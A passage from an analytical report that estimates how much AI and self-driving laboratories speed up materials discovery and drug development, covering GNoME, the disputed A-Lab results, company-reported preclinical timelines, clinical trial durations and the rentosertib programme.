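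Slow measurements are a more basic limit. Measuring how a sample absorbs light takes seconds, but finding out whether it survives in ordinary air can take years, as Canty, Bennett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*. When tests are this slow, choosing experiments one at a time can take longer than choosing them at random. If each sample needs a 30-day stability test and the laboratory can test any number of samples at once, sixty random samples take one month, while ten well-chosen samples take ten months if the algorithm has to see each result before it picks the next. Testing in small batches reduces the wait, but the algorithm then has less information for each choice.

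When a property is slow to measure, laboratories often measure a faster proxy that usually correlates with it. Canty and colleagues warn that these proxies can fail when the search moves to unfamiliar materials, because the correlation may no longer hold. Those are the materials for which a fast search would be most valuable. *Return on Experiment* (2026) proposes dividing the information a laboratory gains by the time, money and computing it uses. This measure would at least show when a laboratory is running many quick experiments but learning little.

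### DeepMind's predicted crystals

The most widely reported claims are about discovering new compounds rather than improving known ones. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystals. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) called this equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. DeepMind had predicted the crystals but had not made any of them. Its GNoME system uses a neural network to suggest arrangements of atoms that should be stable, then checks them with density functional theory, a standard way of calculating a crystal's energy from quantum mechanics. A compound counts as stable if it cannot lower its energy by breaking up into other compounds. About 380,000 of the crystals passed the strictest version of this test.

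Merchant and Cubuk noted that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the 380,000 crystals, as evidence that the predictions were realistic. That share, about 0.2%, isn't a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others and published papers rarely report compounds that failed to form.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" of predictions that were at once new, credible and useful. Nearly 42,000 entries, or 11%, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium, and a tonne of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and matched all ten to structures already in the main database of known crystals.

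Many of the matches arise because the calculations treat crystals as if they were at absolute zero, where each element occupies its own positions. In a hot furnace, similar atoms tend to swap places. One entry puts the metals terbium and samarium in separate layers, although the two have the same charge and nearly the same size. In reality they would almost certainly mix, producing a variant of a known type of compound. Cheetham and Seshadri still thought the method was promising, but said it needed more input from people who make crystals.

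### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

On the same day as DeepMind's announcement, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and DeepMind reported that a robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The current version of Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, gives the result as 36 out of 57 and no longer describes the compounds as new to science.

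The A-Lab starts with a compound that calculations predict to be stable. A model trained on published recipes proposes up to five ways to make it. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them in one of four furnaces, grind the product and measure how it scatters X-rays. Other models compare the resulting pattern with patterns calculated for known and predicted crystals. If the target makes up less than half of the product, a planning algorithm chooses different ingredients, avoiding any that have already reacted to form compounds that did not turn into the target.

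In 17 days the A-Lab tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and 30% of them produced their target. Recipes from the literature model produced 30 of the 36 compounds, and the planning algorithm accounted for the other six. Most of the results therefore came from past chemists' recipes and fast robots, rather than from the laboratory learning from its own experiments. It failed on 17 targets, 11 of them because the reactions were too slow. Two more targets formed when people reground some of the failed samples and heated them to higher temperatures.

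Within days of publication, the chemist Robert Palgrave of University College London pointed out serious problems with the analysis. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues, including Palgrave, examined all the claimed compounds and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal, although the predictions had given each element its own positions. In other cases, a mixture of known substances explained the X-ray pattern better than the target did. They argued that the software had mostly looked for evidence of the target rather than of anything else.

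Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that the automated analysis was at "completely novice human level". Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, thought the approach was worth publishing but agreed that an expert still had to check what the robots had made. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, had already replied that a human could certainly analyse the samples better. He said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can do, and published more data to support the identifications.

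In a 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues said that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, and after reanalysing the patterns by hand, they judged four of the remaining 40 successes inconclusive. They also changed the end of the paper's title from "novel materials" to "inorganic materials".

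The correction does not fully settle the dispute, because the two sides count different things. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made if its atoms are partly mixed, while Leeman and colleagues would call many of the same samples known compounds, and both descriptions of what was in the crucible can be accurate. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reasonably concludes that the record supports the claim that a robotic laboratory can run such a campaign, but that future campaigns need a second, independent way of identifying their products. In February 2026, Brown and colleagues still used the old figure, crediting the A-Lab with 41 new compounds.

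The A-Lab's result is not a measured speed-up either. Two compounds a day is fast, but no human team attempted the same 57 targets, so there is no human rate to compare it with.

### How often predicted compounds form

Other chemists have since tested how reliable the databases of predicted compounds are. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that at least one of three large databases listed as stable or nearly so. They applied a stricter test than the A-Lab, counting a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three of the 34 passed. A fourth sample had a new structure, but it was not the predicted one, and chemists had already listed its composition in 1974. In ten other cases, the elements mixed instead of taking their predicted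 places.

Some of the predicted compounds that failed to form in this test might form by another route. Di Gianluca and colleagues melted the ingredients together in an electric arc, which is quick and cheap but doesn't suit every compound, whereas the A-Lab tried an average of six recipes per target.

Success rates elsewhere vary widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all previously unreported, by staying within a single well-understood chemical family. Another group made none of its 15. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) used AI to select 80 targets that looked new and possible to make. The chemists prepared 24 samples, but eight stuck to their crucibles and were unusable. Seven of the other 16 matched their targets, and according to Di Gianluca and colleagues, six of those seven were already known.

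Better software could prevent many of these failures. A model that needs only the chemical formula estimated a probability of 20% or less that the atoms would mix in each of Di Gianluca and colleagues' three successes. Filtering out targets with a high probability of mixing would have saved the chemists a lot of work. But predicting compounds faster does not help much while chemists have to test several candidates for each one that forms, and a compound that forms may still have no use.

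### The study that MIT disowned

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) says the data in a high-profile study of AI and materials research cannot be trusted. For about six months, the study seemed to be direct evidence that AI speeds up the whole path from a new material to a product. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an MIT doctoral student in economics, published it as a working paper in November 2024. He claimed that teams using an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. Two leading MIT economists praised the paper, and the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress cited it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

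MIT then investigated. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), it said that it had no confidence in the truth of the research and that the paper should be withdrawn from public discussion.

The withdrawal matters because the paper claimed to measure what the other studies leave out. It covered an ordinary company instead of a demonstration laboratory, and it followed the effect through to products. Its results were also plausible, with a large gain in discovery that shrank on the way to market, much as Amdahl's law would suggest. This may be part of why so many people believed them, but it does not make them evidence. A forecaster who relied on the paper should go back to whatever estimate the other evidence supports, with a wider range of uncertainty, but the withdrawal does not show that AI fails to help industrial researchers.

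### Newer laboratories and companies

In recent work, too, the search is fast but the product is unfinished. *Inside a Self-Driving Lab for Materials Discovery*, a first-hand account of a project with Alán Aspuru-Guzik's group in Toronto, describes a search for organic molecules that could serve as lasers. The researchers designed 252 candidates and chose 51 by calculation. Robots then made, purified and measured about 15 a day, while a single molecule can take days or weeks by hand. Two of the 51 looked promising as lasers in the near infrared, where such materials are rare.

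To work this fast, the researchers chose molecules that dissolve well, so that they could make thin films from a solution. For careful work on devices, engineers often prefer to deposit films from vapour in a vacuum chamber, which is much slower. This faster process is further from the one a manufacturer might use, and the researchers still have to build devices and test how long they last.

American national laboratories are also expanding their automated research. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory uses robots to design and run battery experiments, as AZoM's *Open Source AutoLabs Tool Speeds Battery Science Innovation at PNNL* (2026) reported in July. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes AI agents that run a complex type of materials simulation from start to finish. In October, SLAC (2026), a national laboratory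 in California, announced that it would lead a government-funded project on automated catalyst discovery and take part in eight others, including one on microelectronics. The tools and funding are new, so it is too early to expect products from them.

Brown and colleagues estimate that private investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into automated laboratories. Two of the best-known companies are Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs, which was founded by a co-creator of ChatGPT and one of the GNoME researchers. Neither appears to have brought a new material to market yet. Established companies are interested too. Andrew Cooper, a chemist whose Liverpool laboratory built a well-known mobile robot, wrote in Science in Parliament (2025) that almost all research-intensive industries have a "lab of the future" programme, though some exist mostly on paper.

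Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tested seven language models on finding insulating materials that conduct heat well, which would help to cool stacked chips. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found an average of four candidates per run that passed the computer checks. Only one candidate from any of the models had a plausible recipe, so AI has so far been much better at proposing such materials than at working out how to make them. Newer models may do better, and the company is trying to make the candidates in its own laboratory.

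### From a new compound to a product

A compound that forms in a crucible is still far from a commercial product, because manufacturers have to make it in quantity and make it pure enough to use. The A-Lab produces a few grams at a time, which is enough to test in a device. A furnace that holds tonnes heats and cools unevenly, so a reaction that works in a crucible may not work at that scale. The A-Lab also stopped looking for a better recipe once the target compound made up more than half of a sample, and many of its samples contained prominent by-products, whereas chipmakers worry about impurities at the level of parts per billion.

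Lifetime tests come next. Engineers can shorten them by raising the temperature or voltage, but they have to assume that the material fails the same way under harsher conditions, and they need long tests to check that assumption. Finally, each customer tests the material in its own product. A chipmaker that changes one layer also has to check that the new layer survives every later manufacturing step, some of which are hot or corrosive.

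There is little systematic data on how long this takes. The US government's Materials Genome Initiative estimated in 2011 that a new class of materials typically takes 10 to 20 years to go from initial research to first use. Individual cases fit that estimate. John Goodenough's group reported in 1980 that lithium cobalt oxide made a good battery electrode, and Sony sold the first batteries containing it in 1991. Intel announced in November 2003 that it had found a working combination of new materials for its transistor gates, and it shipped the first chips with them four years later. Intel used the materials in its own chips, and the four years don't include the time it spent finding them.

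Suppose that a material takes 15 years, of which the search takes three, and that a self-driving laboratory makes the search 18 times as fast. By the stage formula, the total falls to 12.2 years, a speed-up of 1.23. An infinitely fast search would raise the speed-up only to 1.25. The three years are an assumption. If the search took half of the 15 years, the same laboratory would give a speed-up of 1.9.

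Automated laboratories could also help with the later stages. Brown and colleagues switched their system from coating small spinning samples to spraying, which is easier to scale up. Other groups have used self-driving laboratories to improve the printing of solar cells on long rolls, and chip companies use similar algorithms to tune process recipes. When researchers replayed old battery data, algorithms found the longest-lived cells with two to five times fewer tests than random choice. Fewer tests save money and equipment, but each battery still takes just as long to wear out.

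No published case shows an automated laboratory shortening the whole path from a new compound to routine use. Canty and colleagues say that few systems are relevant enough to industry to attract wide funding, and Brown and colleagues discuss commercial products only in terms of what they expect to happen. The lack of such a case is weaker evidence against the laboratories than it sounds, because the first self-driving laboratory for materials dates only from 2016. If a material it discovered that year took the usual 10 to 20 years, it would reach the market between 2026 and 2036.

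## AI drug discovery before human trials

Drug companies search for molecules much as automated laboratories search for materials, but far more of their results have left the laboratory. By March 2026, researchers had counted 129 drug candidates in human trials that were developed with AI's help, according to *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), a Reuters story republished by Ya Libnan. Some companies say AI lets them find a candidate two to four times as fast. However, the evidence supports a speed-up of only about 1.3 to 2 times from the start of a project to the first human dose.

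### From a target to the first human dose

Most drug projects start with a target, usually a protein that contributes to a disease. Chemists look for a hit, a molecule that binds to the target, and develop it into a lead, which binds strongly to the target but not to other proteins. They then improve the lead until the body absorbs it, tolerates it and keeps it long enough for it to work. The company nominates the best version as its preclinical candidate, makes a larger and purer batch, and gives it to animals for several weeks. If the results are good, the company asks a regulator for permission to test it in people.

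Estimates of how long drug development takes before human trials usually come from a 2010 analysis by Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder, 2016) cites its figures of 4.5 years for discovery and one year for preclinical development, the stage between the nomination of a drug candidate and the first human dose. The durations and success rates below are Paul and colleagues' estimates.

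| Stage | Years | Projects that succeed | What AI can do | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target to hit | 1.0 | 80% | Screen millions of molecules on a computer | Confirming that they bind |
| Hit to lead | 1.5 | 75% | Propose new molecules and predict how tightly they bind | Making and testing them |
| Lead optimisation | 2.0 | 85% | Predict absorption, breakdown and toxicity | Synthesis, cell tests and mouse studies |
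| Preclinical development | 1.0 | 69% | Help to analyse results and write reports | Manufacturing a batch and dosing animals |

The 4.5 years don't include the time spent choosing the target. Software can help with that choice too, by combining evidence from papers, databases and patients' tissue, work that might otherwise take a team months. But a quick choice is not necessarily a good one, and nobody learns whether the target was right until patients have taken the drug.

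Animal studies are the stage that AI can shorten least. Predicting toxicity helps chemists discard bad molecules earlier, but it doesn't shorten the studies themselves, which run for a set time, such as 28 days. Regulators may eventually require fewer of them. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to replace some animal studies with computer models and tests on human cells, starting with antibody drugs.

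### One round of designing, making and testing molecules

Chemists call their build-test loop a design-make-test-analyse round. Suppose a team has a molecule that binds well to its target protein, but the liver destroys it within an hour. A generative model proposes thousands of variants, and other models predict how tightly each will bind and how long it will last. The chemists choose 20 to make. Each takes several chemical reactions and then purification, and the team may have to order the ingredients from a supplier. Biologists test the molecules on the purified protein, on cells and on liver enzymes, and give the best two or three to mice. The team adds the results to its data and starts again.

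The predictions are improving quickly. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug company founded within Google's parent, Alphabet, said its software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how molecules fit into proteins. The software also estimates how tightly the molecules bind, which helps chemists decide which ones to make (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*, 2026).

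Better predictions reduce the number of rounds more than they shorten each round. If an eight-week round consists of one week of design, four of synthesis, two of testing and one of analysis, software that did the design and analysis instantly would still leave six weeks.

In a well-known 2019 demonstration, the AI drug company Insilico Medicine took 21 days to design six molecules to block DDR1, an enzyme involved in fibrosis. Making and testing them took another 25 days, so physical work took up more than half of the round. The review *Digital Alchemy* reports that four of the molecules were potent against the purified enzyme, two also worked in cells, and the best behaved well in mice.

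The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk reports savings in both the number and the length of rounds. It told Reuters that AI had cut the number from about eight to three, and the length of each from eight weeks to four. Without overlap, that is

$$8 \times 8 = 64 \text{ weeks} \quad\longrightarrow\quad 3 \times 4 = 12 \text{ weeks}$$

and a speed-up of 5.3 for this part of the project. The company gave no breakdown of the shorter round, but halving it probably took faster synthesis and testing as well as faster design. The saving is 52 weeks. If the rounds were part of a three-year search for a candidate, and nothing else changed, the search would now take two years, a speed-up of 1.5.

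### What the companies report

Insilico Medicine has published unusually detailed figures. Fierce Biotech's *Insilico Medicine provides benchmark timelines from its 22 AI-designed drug candidates* reported that the company made an average of about 70 molecules per project before choosing one, and that it found a candidate for inflammatory bowel disease in 12 months. By 2026, Insilico had 31 candidates and said it typically took 12 to 18 months to find one, compared with 2.5 to more than four years by conventional methods.

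In 2020, the British company Exscientia and the Japanese drug company Sumitomo said their exploratory research on DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, had taken under 12 months instead of the typical 4.5 years. Recursion, an American company that bought Exscientia in 2024, said its cancer drug REC-1245 went from target identification to formal safety studies in under 18 months, more than twice as fast as the industry average.

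Large drug companies have recently started giving figures too. Novartis's head of research told Reuters that the average time from the start of a project to a drug candidate had fallen from three years to 18–24 months.

| Company | What it timed | New duration | Old duration | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exscientia | Exploratory research for one drug | Under 12 months | 4.5 years | Over 4.5 |
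| Insilico | Project start to candidate | 12–18 months | 2.5 to over 4 years | About 1.7–4 |
| Recursion | Target identification to formal safety studies, one drug | Under 18 months | Industry average | Over 2 |
| Novartis | Project start to candidate, average | 18–24 months | 3 years | 1.5–2 |

The Novartis figure is the most useful because it compares the company's average with its own earlier average, whereas Exscientia compared its fastest work with an industry-wide estimate. However, Novartis did not say how many projects its average covers or whether they were as difficult as the earlier ones.

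Much of the variation in the speed-ups comes from the old durations used for comparison. Insilico's 12 to 18 months is a speed-up of 3 to 4.5 times over Paul and colleagues' 4.5 years, but only 2 to 3 times over the three years that Novartis used to need. Paul and colleagues made their estimate 16 years ago, when companies were already using computers to design molecules.

The number of molecules made per candidate falls much more than the time does. Exscientia put the industry's usual number at about 2,500, some 36 times as many as Insilico makes. Time falls less because chemists make molecules in batches, and a batch of ten can take almost as long as a batch of 100.

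None of these figures extends to the first human dose, but the timeline of Insilico's best-known drug, rentosertib, does. The drug is now in a late-stage trial. *Preliminary phase 2a readout for a novel drug discovered and designed* reports that Insilico nominated it in February 2021, 18 months after the company's software first identified it. Insilico then tested it in animal models of lung, kidney and skin fibrosis. A few volunteers received a tiny dose that November, and the phase 1 trial, the usual first test of a drug's safety in people, began in February 2022. Preclinical development therefore took a year, the same as in Paul and colleagues' estimate. Compared with that estimate, Insilico was 3 times as fast in reaching nomination but 2.2 times as fast in reaching phase 1. These ratios slightly understate the gain, since Insilico's 18 months included work on choosing the target.

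### Isomorphic's first trials

Isomorphic has some of the field's best prediction software and has raised $7.7 billion over three funding rounds, but it has missed its own schedule. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in early 2025 that its AI-designed drugs would be in trials by the end of that year. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). Isomorphic Labs (2026) said when it announced its latest funding on 17 November 2026 that it had positive preclinical results and was moving its first drugs "towards clinical trials", but it gave no date.

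A conventional company founded in 2021 that needed 5.5 years to reach its first human dose would do so in 2026 or 2027, so Isomorphic's first drug will reach human trials at about the usual time. Its software may still save time, because Isomorphic spent its early years building the models and announced its first partnerships with large drug companies only in January 2024. Later projects can reuse the models, so they will be a better test of whether the software speeds up development. But Hassabis was too optimistic about the date of the first trial, and anyone who had forecast it from the software's accuracy would have been too.

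### Familiar targets

Some of the fastest projects began with targets that known molecules already acted on. DSP-1181 acts on a serotonin receptor that an anxiety drug has targeted since the 1980s. Insilico's 12-month candidate for bowel disease blocks enzymes that approved anaemia drugs also block. The DDR1 enzyme also had known inhibitors, and in 2020 the chemists Patrick Walters and Mark Murcko pointed out that Insilico's best molecule closely resembled ponatinib, an approved cancer drug.

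In 2022, Jayatunga, Xie and colleagues found in *AI in small-molecule drug discovery* that more than 60% of the targets AI drug companies had disclosed were enzymes such as kinases, which chemists know well. Companies can train models for such targets on published data about hundreds or thousands of molecules. The same data help conventional chemists, so an AI project should be compared with a conventional project on the same target, which would probably take less than 4.5 years. Sanofi's head of AI strategy told Reuters that it may take some time to extend the gains beyond the diseases for which the company has the most data of its own.

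*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a perspective article in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery, distinguishes finding a molecule that binds from finding a drug, which has to meet many more requirements. Software performs best on binding, where data are plentiful. Data on how a molecule affects a whole animal are much scarcer.

### Candidates that companies dropped

DSP-1181 was the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, but Sumitomo stopped developing it after phase 1. Exscientia dropped another quickly discovered candidate, the cancer drug EXS-21546, in October 2023 because it doubted that patients could take a high enough dose to benefit without too many side effects. In August 2025 Schrödinger, which designs molecules with physics simulations and machine learning, halted its leukaemia drug SGR-2921 after two treatment-related deaths, as IntuitionLabs notes.

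Three failures do not show that AI produces worse candidates. Paul and colleagues estimate that about 31% of ordinary candidates fail before reaching people, and nearly half of the rest fail in phase 1. The failures matter here because a company can nominate a candidate sooner by testing it less beforehand, but it then finds some of the faults later.

Suppose a conventional team needs three years to find a drug candidate and one more for preclinical development, which 69% of candidates survive. If the team starts again after each failure, it needs an average of 4/0.69, or 5.8, years for every drug that reaches human trials. A second team finds candidates in half the time, so each attempt takes 2.5 years. If 69% of its candidates also survive, it averages 3.6 years per drug, 1.6 times as fast as the first team. It is faster overall only if more than 43% survive, because 2.5/0.43 is also 5.8.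 The time a company takes to nominate a candidate is therefore hard to interpret unless the company also reports how many of its candidates survived and how many projects never produced one. Paul and colleagues estimate that about half of discovery projects never produce a candidate.

### Assessments from outside the companies

Independent reviewers generally accept that AI has made early discovery faster, but they disagree about how much this matters. In a 2025 review, Niazi called AI a valuable complement to older methods, not a replacement for them. Scientific Computing World's *Why AI drug revolution hasn't delivered* reports that companies have cut some early work from years to months, but that no drug discovered by AI has yet completed its trials and reached patients. No outside group appears to have timed AI projects against similar conventional ones.

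The number of candidates in trials is indirect evidence of how much AI speeds up discovery. The count of 129 was up 10% from about 117 eight months earlier, slower growth than one might expect if AI had doubled the speed of discovery across the industry. But most drugs that entered trials in early 2026 came from projects that began several years before, when the software was weaker, and the total also falls whenever a company drops a candidate. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor at the University of Chicago who helped compile the count, told Reuters that he expects a sharp increase within three years.

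Jayatunga and colleagues, at the consultancy BCG and the research charity Wellcome, come closest to comparing AI projects with historical ones over the same stages. They reconstructed timelines from public information and found several AI projects that had finished all discovery and preclinical work in under four years, compared with a historical five to six. That is a speed-up of at least 1.25 to 1.5 times, though only for projects that succeeded. *Unlocking the potential of AI in drug discovery* (2023), a later report by Wellcome and BCG, estimated that AI could save 25% to 50% of the time and cost up to the preclinical stage, a speed-up of 1.3 to 2 times. Sanofi similarly expects AI to cut early discovery by 20% to 25% within two years and perhaps by half within five, across more than 100 projects.

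### A range for the preclinical speed-up

A speed-up of 1.5 to 2.5 times seems defensible for the time from project start to drug candidate. Novartis's average is in the lower half of that range, and Insilico's results are around the top when measured against a three-year baseline. Higher figures depend on single projects or an old baseline. The range applies to companies with good data and fairly familiar targets, and it could soon be too low if the software keeps improving and robots do more of the synthesis.

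Preclinical development then adds about a year, which AI has hardly shortened so far. If discovery used to take *d* years and now goes *s* times faster, the speed-up from project start to first human dose is

$$S = \frac{d + 1}{d/s + 1}$$

This gives 1.4 to 2.0 if *d* is 4.5 years, and 1.3 to 1.8 if *d* is three years. The consultancy McKinsey's *Fast to first-in-human* argues that companies have neglected the stage after nomination and could still save much time there, mostly by organising the work better.

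Discovery and preclinical development take 5.5 of the 13.5 years in Paul and colleagues' estimates, or 41% of the cycle. McKinsey puts the average time from nomination to launch at about 12 years, which would reduce the share to a third. With discovery at 4.5 years, the defensible range for time saved is 1.5 to 2.7 years. If the steps after nomination take as long as before, the whole cycle becomes 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast.

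## Clinical trials and total drug development time

Once a company has nominated a drug candidate, the rest of the work takes at least as long as it used to. Development times rose again in 2025 after two years of improvement, according to *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) from the IQVIA Institute, which is part of a company that runs trials for drug makers. Drugs developed with AI seem more likely to pass their first trial, but nothing suggests they get through trials sooner. The best evidence that trials can be much faster comes from the COVID-19 vaccines, and AI had little to do with their speed.

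### What each phase has to show

A phase 1 trial tests whether people tolerate a drug and how their bodies absorb and remove it. The participants are usually a few dozen healthy adults, who start with small doses. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes a phase 1 trial of Insilico's drug rentosertib with 78 healthy participants. Phase 2 trials give the first real evidence of whether a drug works, usually in dozens to a few hundred patients, and help the company choose a dose. In phase 3, a larger group takes the drug, often for longer, and doctors compare them with patients who receive a placebo or the standard treatment.

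If the results are good, the company applies for approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes two months to check that the application is complete, then aims to review a new drug in ten months, or six if it has priority.

The length of a trial depends mostly on how quickly hospitals find patients and how long each patient must stay in it:

$$T = \frac{N}{s \times r} + f + c$$

Here *N* is the number of patients, *s* the number of trial sites, *r* the number of patients each site recruits per month, *f* the time each patient stays in the trial, and *c* the time it takes to check and analyse the data. For example, in its phase 3 trial of rentosertib, Insilico plans to recruit 320 patients at about 50 sites and treat each for a year (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). The trial's schedule implies that a typical site recruits one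 patient every four months, so recruiting takes 320/(50 × 0.25), or about 26 months. Treating the last patient takes another 12 months and analysis about one, for a total of about 39 months.

More effective drugs could shorten trials by reducing the number of patients needed. The number needed to detect an effect falls with the square of the effect's size, so a drug with 1.4 times the effect needs about half as many patients. But regulators also want enough patients to reveal uncommon side effects, and a larger effect doesn't reduce that number.

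Phase 1 trials average less than a year in most fields except cancer, rare diseases, vaccines and dermatology, according to the IQVIA Institute (2023). The average phase 3 trial lengthened from 2.2 years in 2010 to 2.7 in 2018. The institute attributes long trials to the difficulty of finding patients with rare diseases and to longer follow-up after treatment.

Programmes also lose time between trials. The company has to analyse the results, decide whether to continue, raise money, agree the next trial's design with regulators, make more of the drug and sign up hospitals. People in the industry call this time "white space". It totalled 17 months per programme in 2024, down from 32 in 2022, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics*.

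### Why development time rose in 2025

The totals in this table run from the start of phase 1 to approval. Most come from Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an IQVIA executive. IQVIA (2025) gives the total for 2022 and the recruiting time for 2023.

| Year | Total time | Time to recruit patients for a trial | Gaps between trials |
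|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10.1 years | – | 32 months |
| 2023 | 9.7 years | 16.2 months | – |
| 2024 | 8.9 years | 14.9 months | 17 months |
| 2025 | 10 years | 16.3 months | About 20 months |

The last figure is the 17 months for 2024 plus the three-month increase that the institute reported for 2025. IQVIA (2026) describes the ten years as a median, so half of programmes took at least that long.

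Small changes from year to year mean little. In 2025 IQVIA put the 2024 total at 9.3 years and the recruiting time at 15.9 months, but a year later it put them at 8.9 years and 14.9 months. The mix of trials also affects the figures, as it did for the Pentagon's weapon programmes. Cancer trials recruit slowly. They recruited slightly faster in 2025, but they made up a larger share of the trials that finished recruiting, so the overall recruiting time rose (IQVIA, 2026).

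The figures show that AI has not yet shortened drug development for the industry as a whole. The increase does not show that AI fails to speed up trials, because a ten-year programme that ended in 2025 began around 2015, when AI companies were only starting to put drugs into trials.

### Success rates of AI-developed drugs

Jayatunga and colleagues published the first systematic count of drugs from AI-focused companies in 2024 and found 75 that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports the counts behind their success rates as 21 of 24 drugs in phase 1 (88%) and 4 of 10 in phase 2 (40%). The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts historical success rates at 40–65% in phase 1 and about 40% in phase 2.

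With so few drugs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 69% to 96% for the phase 1 success rate and 17% to 69% for the phase 2 rate. The phase 1 advantage is probably more than luck, but the true phase 2 rate could be anywhere from less than half the usual rate to well above it.

IQVIA's newer analysis is fairer because it compares AI programmes at small drug companies with other programmes at companies of the same kind and size. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of the AI programmes succeeded in phase 1 over the latest three years, a substantially higher rate than for the others. The two groups did about equally well in phase 2. Too few AI drugs have finished phase 3 to compare. Roland calls the sample relatively small, because IQVIA counted only programmes whose use of AI it could verify.

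The two phases test different things, which may explain the pattern. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and software has become good at predicting which molecules the body will tolerate and absorb. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* argues that AI has not yet reduced the risk that it won't. In most of the programmes IQVIA examined, companies used AI to design a molecule, typically for a target that biologists already knew.

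That also suggests a less flattering explanation. Critics point out that drugs for well-studied targets are less likely to have safety problems, whoever designs them. Matching companies by size does not remove this difference. Another worry is that AI companies might be rushing weak drugs into trials. Roland argues convincingly that if they were, more of those drugs should fail in phase 2, and so far they don't.

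### More approvals from programmes of the same length

A higher success rate increases the number of drugs that reach approval but does not make any of them arrive sooner. *Evolution of drug development* (Aitken, 2024) reports that from 2014 to 2023, 52% of drugs succeeded in phase 1, 39% in phase 2, 64% in phase 3 and 86% at regulatory review. Multiplied together, these rates give a drug entering phase 1 an 11% chance of approval. If the phase 1 rate were 75% and the others stayed the same, the chance would be 16%.

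| Programmes needed for one approval | Entering phase 1 | Entering phase 2 | Entering phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rates | 9.0 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| Phase 1 success raised to 75% | 6.2 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| Phase 2 success raised to 56% instead | 6.2 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

A company that starts nine drugs a year would eventually get about 1.45 approvals a year instead of one, but a programme that took ten years before would still take ten. A higher phase 1 success rate also doesn't change the number of phase 2 and phase 3 programmes per approval, and those trials are the expensive ones. An equal proportional improvement in phase 2 would save much more money, but AI has not yet produced one.

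Higher success rates save time when a company has to start again after each failure, as with preclinical candidates. The effect is smaller when many companies work on the same disease at once. For a chip machine that only one company makes, a lower risk of failure could therefore bring the expected completion date forward, even if a successful programme took as long as before.

### Rentosertib from target to phase 3

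Rentosertib has gone further through trials than most AI-designed drugs, and its dates are unusually well documented. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico used software to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and design molecules to block it. The early molecules bound tightly but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too quickly, so chemists had to improve them.

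In the phase 2a trial, a small early phase 2 study, doctors at 22 sites in China randomly assigned 71 patients to 12 weeks of either a placebo or the drug at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Neither doctors nor patients knew who was getting which treatment. The trial mainly tested safety, and Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo.

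The trial also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. This volume, which normally shrinks as the disease advances, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 in those taking the placebo. This is encouraging because existing drugs slow the decline without reversing it. But each group had only about 18 patients, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

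Insilico dosed the first phase 3 patient on 9 September 2026. In the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, the lead investigator said that approval would take three to four years if things went well. The company expects to recruit the last patient in November 2028, have results in December 2029, apply for approval in March 2030 and receive it in September 2030, four years after the first dose.

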